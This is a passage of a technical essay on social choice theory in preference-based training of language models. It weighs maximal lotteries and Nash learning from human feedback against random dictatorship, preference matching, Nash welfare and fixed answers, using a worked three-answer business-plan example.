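Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a procedure that leads a group to these shares. It uses an urn of balls, each labelled with one option. In every round, a random person draws two balls, and the option she prefers becomes the group's decision for that round. She relabels the losing ball to match the winner and puts both back. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, because otherwise all but one of the options would eventually disappear from the urn. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the urn is large enough and random relabelling is rare enough, the long-run frequencies of the decisions come close to a maximal lottery.

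The business-plan population shows why. Suppose the urn holds 30% A balls, 50% B balls and 20% C balls, and ignore the random relabelling. In an average 100 rounds, 18 turn a B ball into an A ball and 12 turn an A ball into a B ball, so A gains 6 balls from B. C likewise gains 6 from A, and B gains 6 from C. Balls keep changing type in this cycle, but on average each type gains as many as it loses, so the shares stay the same.

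Nobody in this process tries to outwit anyone or calculates a probability. A person who cares only about the current round does best by choosing honestly. If people join, leave or change their minds, the mix in the urn starts shifting toward the new lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see procedures like this as a promising way to keep a language model up to date as people's preferences change.

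The urn gives a group a good reason to vary its decisions when it faces the same choice repeatedly, for example when colleagues choose where to have lunch each day. An assistant also answers some questions repeatedly, but the process can need many repetitions, though it can be quick when there is a Condorcet winner. In one simulation with 50 balls, the winner's label was on at least 90% of the balls from round 177 onward, except in three rounds, and by round 177 the process had consulted only 160 of the 900 voters. For a cycle among three equal groups, Brandl and Brandt show a run of 500,000 rounds with 5,000 balls. They acknowledge that over any finite run, the group may spend a significant share of the rounds on poor options, including some that everybody likes less than another option.

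There is another difference between the urn and a model that draws from the lottery. In the urn, somebody chooses between two options before the round is decided. Suppose the person asking about the business plan did the choosing, with the model drawing two answers independently from the lottery and the user keeping the one she preferred. Across all users, A, B and C would still appear 30%, 50% and 20% of the time, but the answers would reach different people:

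| Procedure | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the lottery | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Two draws, and the user keeps one | 55.4% | 13.4% |

A model trained only to match the urn's frequencies would leave out the part of the process that serves the individual user.

### The axioms behind maximal lotteries

Another defence of the lottery needs neither an opponent nor repetition. It lists properties that any reasonable method of collective choice should have and shows that only maximal lotteries have them all. Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved the main results in 2016. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, restate them for a finite number of individual voters, with a weaker continuity condition. One version uses three properties:

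- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together choose it too.
- **Cloning-consistency:** adding clones of one option leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged.
- **Weak Condorcet-consistency:** if an option at least ties with every other, choosing it must be among the permitted outcomes.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the combined result for two towns is a weighted average of their separate results. If no rival policy wins more than half the comparisons in either town, none can win more than half in the two towns combined.

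Only maximal lotteries satisfy all three properties together with some background conditions, such as that copying every voter makes no difference. Random dictatorship satisfies the properties about merging groups and adding clones, but it violates the Condorcet property because when 51% of people prefer one of two answers, it gives that answer only 51% of the time. In another version of the result, Brandl and Brandt replace the Condorcet property and cloning-consistency with a stronger requirement on clones that also specifies how they divide their joint probability.

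Someone who accepts the axioms also has a reason to insist on the particular probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Cubing every margin also gives a mixed policy for the business plan, but with different probabilities. According to Brandl and Brandt, the cubed rule satisfies even the stronger requirement on clones but violates population-consistency.

The axioms also give a reason to randomise. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under the same background conditions, no rule that selects one or more winners without assigning probabilities can be both population-consistent and cloning-consistent.

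How far this carries over to a trained model is less clear. The theorems assume an infinite supply of options. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy the axioms, although Brandl and Brandt report that those rules must still produce approximately maximal lotteries. Training also only approximates the lottery, and any departure from it violates at least one axiom. In their paper on the urn, Brandl and Brandt argue that approximate versions of the properties survive. For instance, a policy close to the lottery selects a Condorcet winner with probability close to one. I don't think this technical gap is the main problem for the axiomatic argument.

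### Always giving the likeliest answer

A developer might accept the lottery as a guide to what people want but still prefer a model that gives the same answer every time. *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (Rivest and Shen, 2010) proposes both a method that draws the winner from the optimal lottery and a deterministic variant that picks the option with the highest probability in that lottery. For the business plan, the variant picks B, the detailed critique. When there is a Condorcet winner, both methods pick it.

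The variant loses the 50% guarantee because A beats B. It also doesn't always pick the fixed answer with the best worst case. If the 40% and 35% groups swap sizes, the lottery becomes A 0.2, B 0.5 and C 0.3, so the variant still picks B. But B now wins only 35% of comparisons with A, while C wins at least 40% against either alternative.

It also loses cloning-consistency. Suppose the critique comes in three wordings that form a majority cycle with equal margins. The lottery gives each wording a probability of one sixth and leaves A, the blunt verdict, at 0.3. A is now the most likely response, even though more people rank it last than any other answer. The developer could avoid this by grouping the wordings before choosing.

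The variant also violates population-consistency, because it can pick the same answer for two groups separately and a different one when they are combined. Suppose the business-plan population is joined by a second population of equal size, in which 52% rank the answers B, A, C and 48% rank them A, B, C. The variant picks B for each population separately. In the combined population, 54% prefer A to B and 62.5% prefer A to C, so it picks A. Every other deterministic rule also violates population-consistency or cloning-consistency.

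I find these drawbacks easier to accept in an assistant than in an election. The developer can deal with clones directly, and users are unlikely to care whether combining two countries' preference data changes the answer unexpectedly. In return, they get a predictable assistant.

### One binding decision or many separate answers

The axioms come from the study of decisions that bind everyone, such as where a town should build its only hospital. An assistant, by contrast, answers each user separately. If the 25% group receives A, the 40% group B and the 35% group C, everyone gets their first choice, so nobody would prefer the lottery. The majority cycle is a problem only when all three groups must share a policy. Population-consistency is also most compelling when merged groups must share an outcome. Personalised answers remove that assumption, but they require the model to know something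 about the user.

Some answers matter to people other than the user. For instance, many people care what an assistant tells others about vaccines and may want a say in it. That makes choosing the answer more like a public decision, but the lottery still doesn't produce a single outcome that everyone shares.

A defender of the lottery can say that the binding decision is the choice of policy. When the model can't tell users apart, the developer has to give them all the same distribution over answers, and people can reasonably expect a collective say in what that distribution is. I think this is the right reply, but it means people are choosing between policies rather than answers, so the natural test is whether a majority would vote to replace the lottery with another policy.

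In the business-plan example, a majority might prefer a policy of always giving A over the lottery. Suppose each person prefers whichever policy is more likely to give her the better answer. The 25% group ranks A first, so it prefers always getting A. The 35% group ranks the answers C, A, B. For them, the lottery is better than A when it gives C, with probability 0.2, and worse when it gives B, with probability 0.5, so they also prefer always getting A. The two groups together make up 60% of the population.

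The lottery ties with A in the earlier calculation because that calculation averages over individual comparisons. This gives extra weight to the 40% group, who rank A last and get something better from the lottery 70% of the time. In a vote between whole policies, each person counts once, however much one policy improves her chances of getting an answer she prefers. Every policy in this example, including every mixture, loses such a vote to some other policy. The result could change if people care much more about some differences between answers than others, but pairwise preferences don't measure how much people care.

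## Fairness before the draw

The ex ante argument for a lottery judges a policy by people's chances before the draw. It relies on the possibility that a policy may be fairer than an alternative that a majority prefers. When people have conflicting claims and the model can give only one answer, a lottery can give each of them a chance, including those who would be certain to lose under a fixed answer. If the model always encourages the user (C), the 25% of people who rank the answers A, B, C get their last choice every time. Under the maximal lottery, they get their first choice with probability 0.3.

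### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The argument goes back to a dispute in welfare economics. In 1955, John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that society should value a gamble as a rational individual does, by averaging the values of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

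Diamond (1967) objected to this premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose two people equally deserve an indivisible good, so giving it to either one is equally valuable. On Harsanyi's account, tossing a coin is then no better than giving the good to the first person, because the average of two equal values is that same value. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

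Harsanyi defended his premise in 1975 by arguing that people who decide for others should be at least as rational as when they decide for themselves, so the usual rules for valuing gambles still apply. In his view, a coin toss can have useful effects, such as preventing an official from favouring friends, but the chance has no value of its own.

If Harsanyi is right, no lottery over answers can be better than the best answer in it. We can apply this to the business plan by giving each person 2 points for her first choice, 1 for her second and 0 for her last. The table shows each group's expected score and the average over the whole population.

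| Policy | 25% group (A, B, C) | 40% group (B, C, A) | 35% group (C, A, B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Maximal lottery | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| One third each | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Always giving C has the highest average score, so someone who didn't know which group she belonged to and cared only about her expected score would choose it over any lottery. But always giving C leaves the 25% group with a score of 0. The maximal lottery raises the lowest group score from 0 to 0.7 and lowers the average by 0.10. The 35% group's score falls from 2 to 0.7, while the other two groups' scores rise.

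In Diamond's case, the coin toss loses nothing because both outcomes are equally good. A lottery here would also lose nothing if the three groups were equal in size, since each answer would then average 1.00. When the groups are unequal, a defender of the lottery has to argue that fairness is worth some loss in the average.

Even then, the maximal lottery is not the obvious choice, because a uniform draw has the same average score and gives every group the same score. The averages are equal because a policy's average score depends only on how often people prefer its answer to one picked at random from the three, and the maximal lottery ties with every policy, including the random pick.

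The points are an assumption, but the 35% group does better under a uniform draw however many points a second choice is worth. The maximal lottery gives this group its first choice 20% of the time and its last choice 50% of the time, while a uniform draw gives it each of these one third of the time.

### Whether a preference is a claim

In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome explains the fairness of lotteries in terms of claims. A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to her is a duty owed to her. If a patient needs a kidney, her need may give her a claim to it. If she would go on to do valuable work, that is another reason to give it to her, but not a claim. Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy both claims equally is to let the kidney go to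 waste. Giving each patient an equal chance of receiving it is a partial substitute for equal satisfaction.

This kind of fairness is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* emphasises that, for Broome, a distribution among people with equal claims can be perfectly fair even if none of them gets anything. By this standard, an assistant that refused to comment on anyone's business plan would be perfectly fair.

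Fairness must therefore be weighed against other considerations. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that only a coin toss is fair, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. The gap between 1.10 and 1.00 in the business-plan example is much smaller, so fairness could plausibly decide the matter there if the people involved have claims.

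A preference for one answer over another is probably not a claim. A paying customer may have a claim to an accurate and competent answer, but all three answers are supposed to be accurate, so any of them would satisfy it. A user who wants a gentler tone gives the developer a reason to provide one, just as a passenger who wants a window seat gives an airline a reason to offer one, but neither preference creates a duty to the person who has it. Most people whose preferences shape the policy will also never ask the question themselves, and it is hard to see what claim they have on an answer to someone else. Users also aren't competing for the same answer the way patients compete for a kidney, since personalised answers could satisfy all of them.

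The argument is stronger if the claim concerns the policy, since each person can reasonably demand that her preferences count as much as anyone else's. The fair probabilities then depend on what exactly people can demand:

- If each person has an equal claim to decide the answer, each should have the same chance of deciding it. This leads to random dictatorship.
- If each person has an equal claim to a good answer, their expected scores should be equal. In the business-plan example, this leads to the uniform draw.

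Neither demand leads to the maximal lottery, which gives the 35% group's first choice a probability of 0.2 and the 25% group's first choice a probability of 0.3.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first, so the business-plan probabilities are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The three groups score 0.90, 1.15 and 0.95, with an average of 1.02. Both the worst-off group's score and the average are higher than under the maximal lottery.

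In 1977, Allan Gibbard proved that with at least three options and no voter indifferent between any two of them, random dictatorship is the only rule that treats all voters equally, never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, and never lets a voter gain by misreporting her preferences. The last property, called strategyproofness, holds because a voter's report matters only if the draw selects her, and in that case she does best by naming her true favourite.

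The maximal lottery isn't strategyproof. Suppose that 10% of the population, all from the 35% group, falsely report that they prefer A to C. C's majority over A shrinks from 75% to 65%, and the lottery becomes 37.5% A, 37.5% B and 25% C. The probability of their true first choice, C, has risen from 20%, and that of their last choice, B, has fallen from 50%. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would have reduced the probability of C from 35% to 25%. A single annotator has little reason to try this, but an organised group that supplies a lot of feedback might.

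Random dictatorship also avoids the sudden reversals of majority rule. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, observes that theorists usually treat randomisation as a necessary evil for breaking ties impartially. He argues that lotteries can also reflect the diversity of opinion and prevent a "tyranny of the majority". In a choice between two options, he thinks society should pick each with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it, as random dictatorship does.

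#### Why pairwise comparisons are not enough

A developer has to know people's first choices to apply the rule, and pairwise shares usually don't reveal them. Sprumont gives an example with two populations. In one, half the people rank three options 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 3, 2, 1. In the other, half rank them 1, 3, 2 and half rank them 2, 3, 1. Every pairwise comparison is an even split in both populations, but random dictatorship chooses between options 1 and 3 in the first and between options 1 and 2 in the second.

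The business-plan shares happen to be an exception. Nobody with a consistent ranking can agree with all three of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". The shares who agree are 60%, 65% and 75%, which add up to 200%, so everyone must agree with exactly two. Only the three rankings in the example fit this pattern. The 25% who reject the third statement must rank the answers A, B, C, and the same reasoning gives the sizes of the other two groups. If the shares were 60%, 60% and 70% instead, the share of people who rank A first could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

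Sprumont also discusses a rule that makes each option's probability proportional to its Borda score, which can be computed from pairwise shares alone. For the business plan, it gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.37. But even if everyone ranks three options the same way, the rule picks their second choice a third of the time.

Another way to approximate random dictatorship is to change the training data by having a representative sample of people each write or select the answer they like best. A model that learns to imitate those answers will give each kind about as often as people choose it. But if 2% of people would most like the assistant to mock the person asking, 2% of users would get mocked, however much everyone else dislikes it. Gibbard himself thought that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance. It also never gives a compromise that is nobody's favorite, even if half the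 population loves one answer, half loves another and everyone finds the compromise almost as good.

### Preference matching

Preference matching aims for similar proportions but starts from rewards. Shi and colleagues take the idea from a 2024 paper by Xiao and others, who thought it unwise to ignore the minority entirely when 51% of labellers prefer one of two responses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the preference-matching policy gives each response the probability

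$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

With two responses, this is the share of people who prefer each one. With more than two, each person in the Luce model picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights $e^{r(y)}$, so in a large population the formula gives the share of people who rank $y$ first. Preference matching can therefore be seen as random dictatorship with first choices inferred from pairwise comparisons.

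The inference is reliable only to the extent that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to extend preference matching to preferences that don't fit the model, which include majority cycles. Applying the formula anyway to the rewards that RLHF would fit to the business-plan data gives probabilities of 0.27 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.38 for C.

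The formula also handles paraphrases badly. If a reworded critique B′ gets the same reward as B, and the other rewards stay the same, the two together get a probability of 0.52, up from 0.35 for B alone. Random dictatorship would split B's 0.40 between them.

RLHF can reach the preference-matching policy. The idealised formula for its best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, so starting from equal probabilities and setting $\beta = 1$ is enough. Xiao and colleagues reach the same policy with a small change to the RLHF objective.

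Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) can't provide fairness before the draw when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and no two responses tie. The response with the highest reward is then a Condorcet winner, so the unregularised equilibrium policy gives it every time. Changing the payoff doesn't solve the problem either.

#### The impossibility theorem

Shi and colleagues prove this for target policies $\pi^*$ that give every response a positive probability. They look for a game whose only equilibrium policy is the target, and they restrict the payoffs to what a developer could plausibly learn from comparisons. When the two policies give different responses $i$ and $j$, the payoff must be a smooth function $f$ of the ratio $\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j$, which under Bradley–Terry is the odds that a random person prefers $i$ to $j$. When both give the same response, the payoff is a constant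 $d$. Neither $f$ nor $d$ may depend on the target or on the number of responses $n$. Under these restrictions, no choice of $f$ and $d$ makes the target the only equilibrium policy for every $\pi^*$.

The reason is that a unique equilibrium with these properties must leave the rival equally well off whatever it answers. For some number $t$, every response $j$ must satisfy

$$d\,\pi^*_j + \sum_{i \ne j} \pi^*_i \, f\!\left(\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j}\right) = t.$$

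This has to hold for every target. Consider two responses, $j_1$ and $j_2$, and move a little target probability between two others. The sums for $j_1$ and $j_2$ must change by the same amount. With five or more responses, this requirement leaves only functions of the form

$$f(u) = a \log u + b + \frac{k}{u},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are constants. Putting this back into the equation shows that

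$$-a \log \pi^*_j + \bigl(d - b + (n-1)k\bigr)\,\pi^*_j$$

must be the same for every response, even when their target probabilities differ. So $a$ must be zero, and $d$ must equal $b - (n-1)k$. Since the constants can't depend on $n$, $k$ must also be zero. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is an equilibrium and the game no longer singles out the target.

The derivation also shows how to get around the theorem. If the payoffs may depend on $n$, then $b = 0$, $k = -1$ and $d = n - 1$ satisfy the equation, and Shi and colleagues confirm that the target is this game's equilibrium policy. Under Bradley–Terry, a response's payoff is then minus the odds against it when it is compared with a different response, and $n-1$ when it is compared with itself. But for a language model, $n$ is the number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown. Preference matching therefore remains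 possible in principle, but not through a version of NLHF that only transforms pairwise preferences smoothly.

### The ex ante core

Another approach defines fairness by what groups of people could achieve with their share of the probability. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply it to text. Let $N$ be the set of all people and $U_i(p)$ the expected utility of person $i$ under the lottery $p$. The lottery is in the ex ante core if there is no group $S$ and no alternative lottery $p'$ such that

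$$\frac{|S|}{|N|}\, U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. In other words, suppose that a group with 35% of the people could control 35% of the draws but would get nothing from the rest. If some members would gain from this arrangement and none would lose, the group has good reason to reject the lottery.

Always giving C fails this test in the business-plan example. The 25% group gets 0 points, but it could get 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 by using its share of the draws for A. The maximal lottery passes, but it gives the 35% group 0.70 points, exactly what the group could get on its own by using its share for C. If a second choice were worth any less than 1 point, the group would do better on its own and the lottery would fail.

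Maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities, is one way to find a lottery in the core. The product is zero if anyone's expected utility is zero, so this method gives some expected utility to everyone whom some answer could help. In the business-plan example, the three group scores always add up to 3, and the product is greatest when each group's score is proportional to its size. The scores are then 0.75, 1.20 and 1.05, which requires giving A with probability 0.18, B with 0.38 and C with 0.43. If people cared only about getting their first choice, maximising Nash welfare would lead to random dictatorship.

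#### From a lottery over statements to a lottery over tokens

Blair and Larson want to generate a statement that reflects a group's opinions on an issue. They represent each person by a language model prompted with her written opinion, and they take the probability that this model assigns to a statement as her utility for it. Their algorithm calculates every person's utility for every complete statement, finds the lottery $p^*$ over statements with the highest Nash welfare, and turns it into a policy for choosing tokens. The probability of each next token is the total probability under $p^*$ of the statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability under $p^*$ of all statements that begin with the text so far. Drawing tokens this way reproduces $p^*$ exactly, so the token policy is also in the core.

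A small example in the paper shows that such a lottery doesn't always vary its output. One person favours solar power, another favours nuclear power, and there are four possible statements. A call for clean energy with a diverse portfolio has the highest utility for both people (0.56 and 0.63), so the Nash-welfare lottery selects it every time.

To test the guarantee, Blair and Larson built an artificial tree with three tokens to choose from at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible statements. They varied how strongly the simulated people disagreed and calculated how much any group could gain by taking its share of the draws. No group could gain this way under the Nash-welfare policy at any level of disagreement. As disagreement grew, groups could gain more under a uniform draw, and the policy that always chose the statement with the highest total utility became very easy to block.

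This confirms that the calculation works, but it is little evidence of fairness to real people, because the guarantee is about the utilities that the method assigns, and these are rough. Blair and Larson compared a closely related measure, the average log-probability per token, with the ratings that 42 people gave to five statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model was given more of each person's opinion, but they call it "somewhat low" even with the full text. The utility is also the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so a longer statement tends to score lower just because it is longer.

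Computation is another obstacle, since three options at each step already give about 3.5 billion possible 20-token statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at a time from a smaller set of statements. The result is then in the core only relative to that set, and they prove that the resulting loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large. When they generate statements with actual language models, they search for a single statement that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, instead of drawing from a lottery.

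### Whether mixing protects minorities

The rules above allow a test of Liu and colleagues' claim that NLHF preserves minority preferences by mixing. The table gives each rule's results for the business plan. Its last column gives the results for a question with two possible answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. There, the Nash-welfare lottery counts each person's preferred answer as 1 point and the other as 0.

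| Rule | A | B | C | Lowest group score | Average score | Chance of the answer that 49% prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 49% |
| Uniform draw | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Preference matching | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 49% |
| Nash welfare | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 49% |

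The maximal lottery is the least fair to the minority in the last column. The uniform draw can give a minority too much weight, since it would give an answer half the time even if only 1% of people preferred it.

Losing one question may not matter much if a different 49% loses each time, because everyone is then in the majority about half the time. But suppose the same 49% is in the minority on 1,000 such questions, perhaps because they share a religion or a political outlook. The unregularised NLHF policy would give their preferred answer on none of the questions, while random dictatorship would give it on about 490. People who worry about majority rule usually want to protect permanent minorities, which NLHF does not do in this case.

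Liu and colleagues prove that if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are no ties, fully optimised RLHF and NLHF both always give the Condorcet winner. In that case, NLHF does no more for minorities than RLHF, which it is supposed to improve on.

When there is no Condorcet winner, NLHF does mix answers, but it doesn't necessarily give minorities a fair share. In the business-plan example, an answer's probability depends on how many people rank it second, so a small group can do better than a large one. Suppose the group that ranks the answers A, B, C shrinks to 16% and the group that ranks them B, C, A grows to 49%, while the remaining 35% still rank them C, A, B. The maximal lottery becomes A 0.30, B 0.68 and C 0.02. The 16% group then gets its first choice 30% of the time, while the 35% group, more than twice as large, gets its first choice 2% of the time.

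## The objection that each user sees only one draw

Fairness before the draw concerns people's chances, but a user who asks about a business plan receives an answer. No policy beats the maximal lottery, yet whichever answer it produces, a majority would rather have had a particular alternative:

| Answer drawn | Probability | Answer that a majority prefers | Size of that majority |
|---|---|---|---|
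| A (blunt verdict) | 0.3 | C | 75% |
| B (detailed critique) | 0.5 | A | 60% |
| C (encouraging advice) | 0.2 | B | 65% |

The lottery's guarantee is therefore true of the distribution and false of every answer. With ties counted as a half, the lottery $p^*$ satisfies

$$P(p^* \succ q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every distribution } q,$$

but for every answer $y$ there is another answer $y'$ with $P(y' \succ y) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. The two statements are compatible because $y'$ can depend on which answer came up. A critic who has to propose a replacement policy in advance can't beat the lottery. A critic who sees the answer first can always name something that a majority prefers, and over the three possible draws that majority averages 65.5%.

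This happens on every prompt where NLHF mixes, at least when there are no ties, because every response then loses to some other response.

Nobody seems to have published this objection to NLHF or maximal lotteries specifically, and the papers that propose mixed policies don't appear to discuss it. The limitations Maura-Rivero and colleagues list concern measuring preferences, accounting for context and keeping up with changing opinions. Halpern and colleagues write that in a cycle the lottery "records the unresolved disagreement". The distribution does record it, but a user who gets only the blunt verdict can't tell that anyone disagreed.

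Published criticism raises other objections. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), Khalaf, Wang and colleagues use maximal lotteries to compare whole models, and find that the lotteries can favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a Nash-trained model concentrated on complexity and verbosity, although 60% of the annotators preferred a policy that focused on coherence, correctness and helpfulness.

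Blair and Larson nearly concede the objection when they drop their lottery for the many applications that need a single statement. They instead choose the statement that is best for the least satisfied person, but this rule can't select an answer in the business-plan case, because each answer is some group's last choice.

### Every fixed answer loses too

The obvious reply is that no answer would satisfy the critic when majority preferences form a cycle. If the model always gave B, 60% of users would still prefer A.

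Acting on the complaint would not resolve it. Suppose that after the draw the developer replaces every A with C, every B with A and every C with B. On average, 65.5% of users prefer their new answer to the previous one. The developer repeats the replacement, and 69% prefer the new answer. After a third round, which 65.5% prefer, every user has her original answer back. If a majority's preference for something else were enough to reject an answer, the developer would have to keep replacing answers forever.

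But the size of the opposed majority still differs between answers. Always giving B leaves 60% opposed, while the lottery leaves 65.5% opposed on average and 75% whenever it gives A. No mixture can do better than B on this measure, because a mixture's average opposition can't be lower than that of its least opposed answer. So the reply shows that the lottery isn't the only policy with this defect, but it gives no reason to prefer the lottery to B.

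### Judging the rule by its results

A provider doesn't choose one answer for one person. It chooses a rule that will apply to a great many users, so perhaps the rule is the right thing to judge. With a million users asking about their plans, the provider can't foresee who will get which answer, but it can foresee the totals very accurately:

| Policy | Users who get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice |
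|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Always B | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Always C | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |

Always giving C produces slightly more first choices than the lottery and far fewer last choices. This makes it better than the lottery however much a second choice is worth, provided that getting a first choice matters equally to everyone, which pairwise preferences can't confirm.

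Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *When to Ask a Question*, although their subject isn't NLHF. They study a language model that has to guess details a request leaves open, such as whether the user wants a long, polite email or a short, direct one. They measure welfare ex post, by what each user ends up with, and a parameter $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight badly served users get. Their measure raises a user's utility $U$ to the power $1-\gamma$ for each draw, then averages over users and draws. An ex ante measure would average each user's utility over draws before applying the power.

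Park and colleagues show that, on the ex post measure, the model can always do as well by giving one fixed response, based on the information it has about the user, as by choosing among responses at random. The welfare of a random policy is the average welfare of the responses it might give, so at least one of those responses is as good as the mixture. Greater concern about inequality doesn't change this, though it can lead the model to hedge by combining features that suit different users in a single response.

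Even with the same preferences and the same aversion to inequality, the better policy in the business-plan case depends on the order of the two steps. The three choices are again worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and taking square roots ($\gamma = 1/2$) gives priority to people with low scores. Averaging the square roots of the scores users actually receive after the draw favours always C, with 0.89 against 0.80 for the lottery. Averaging the square roots of the groups' expected scores before the draw favours the lottery, with 0.99 against 0.89 for always C.

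### Deciding as if the draw were known

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) offers a reason to judge by results. It argues against the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a decision-maker should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any other option.

In their main example, two children will go blind unless a stranger treats them. An egalitarian medicine would leave both considerably impaired (utility 0.8 each). A riskier medicine would leave one fully sighted (utility 1) and the other severely impaired (utility 0.65), with each child equally likely to get the better outcome. The riskier medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so the principle favours it.

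If the stranger in the example knew which child would lose from the gamble, she would choose the egalitarian medicine, because she cares enough about the worse-off child. She doesn't know, but she can work out that she would choose it whichever child it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. The gamble is in both children's expected interest only because nobody knows who will lose, so that expected interest is a poor justification to offer the child who loses.

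Similarly, the provider can be almost certain that always giving C would produce better totals than random draws for a million users. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle strictly requires the same ranking in every possible case, and luck could give every user her first choice, but the probability is so small that it shouldn't affect the decision.

The lottery also has less initial support than the gamble with the children's sight, because both children gain from the gamble in expectation, while the 35% group can expect to do much worse under the lottery than if the model always gave C.

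The argument needs many users. If the developer is choosing for one person without knowing her ranking, full information would lead it to choose A, B or C, depending on her group. No single answer is best for every group, so the principle doesn't support any particular choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge this limit for choices that affect only one person.

They also distinguish a person's agent, who may have good reason to pursue that person's expected interest, from a public official, who has to consider how everyone ends up. Neither would choose the lottery here. An agent who didn't know the user's ranking would choose C because it has the highest expected score, and an official would choose C because of its totals.

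### Whether the chance itself counts

None of this refutes the view that a chance is worth having for its own sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve borrow a distinction from the philosopher David Wasserman between two accounts of why equal chances are fair. On the "prophylactic" view, they prevent favouritism. On the "distributive" view, they give each person an equal share of something valuable, the chance itself. An unrealised chance does nothing for the loser's well-being, but on the distributive view she was still treated fairly.

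Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't decide between these views, but they show that even the distributive view is compatible with judging results, as long as the description of each result includes the chances people had. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) addresses the same problem.

If the model always gives C for the business plan, 25 users in every 100 get their last choice and never had a chance of anything better. Under the lottery, 34.5 users in every 100 get their last choice, but each of them had some chance of her first, ranging from 20% to 50% depending on her group. A defender of the lottery has to say that these chances justify giving nearly ten more users in every 100 their last choice. That position is coherent but hard to accept, particularly since the chances aren't equal.

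The kind of chance the model provides also matters. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention that objective chances may contribute more to fairness than chances that merely reflect someone's ignorance. A language model normally draws with a pseudorandom number generator, whose starting value already determines the answer. The user's chance may therefore reflect only the fact that nobody has worked out the result yet.

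If ignorance is enough to give a user a chance, a fixed answer gives her one too. For a developer who knows nothing about her, the chance that she gets her first choice is 35% if the model always gives C and 34.5% under the lottery. The lottery helps the 25% group only if the developer describes its members by their rankings, because, described that way, they have no chance under C. Ex ante reasoning in general faces this problem of how to describe people, and *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle isn't completely defined as it stands.

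### Luck over many prompts

Someone who uses an assistant every day gets many draws. How well the good and bad ones balance out depends on whether the user is in the same position each time.

Suppose a user likes encouragement and dislikes detailed criticism, so she is in the 35% group whenever a question like this comes up. Over many prompts, she will get her first choice about 20% of the time and her last choice about 50% of the time. Repetition reduces the role of luck, but she remains worse off than the other groups. After ten such prompts, 11% of people in her position will never have gotten their first choice.

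If her position varies from prompt to prompt in line with the population, the lottery gives her 1.00 point on average. In that case, her results would also vary under a fixed answer, and always giving the equivalent of C would give her 1.10 on average. The lottery is therefore unnecessary for balancing the results of users whose positions vary, and it doesn't remove the disadvantage of users whose positions stay the same.

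The balancing also takes time. When three people rank three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle in one case out of 18. If cycles were equally rare among prompts, a user would need around 1,800 prompts to get 100 draws on prompts with cycles.

The draws must also be independent. Within one conversation they often won't be, because the model's later replies depend on its earlier ones, and a blunt opening verdict can make the later replies blunt too. If a provider fixes the draw for each user, that user's draws aren't independent at all.

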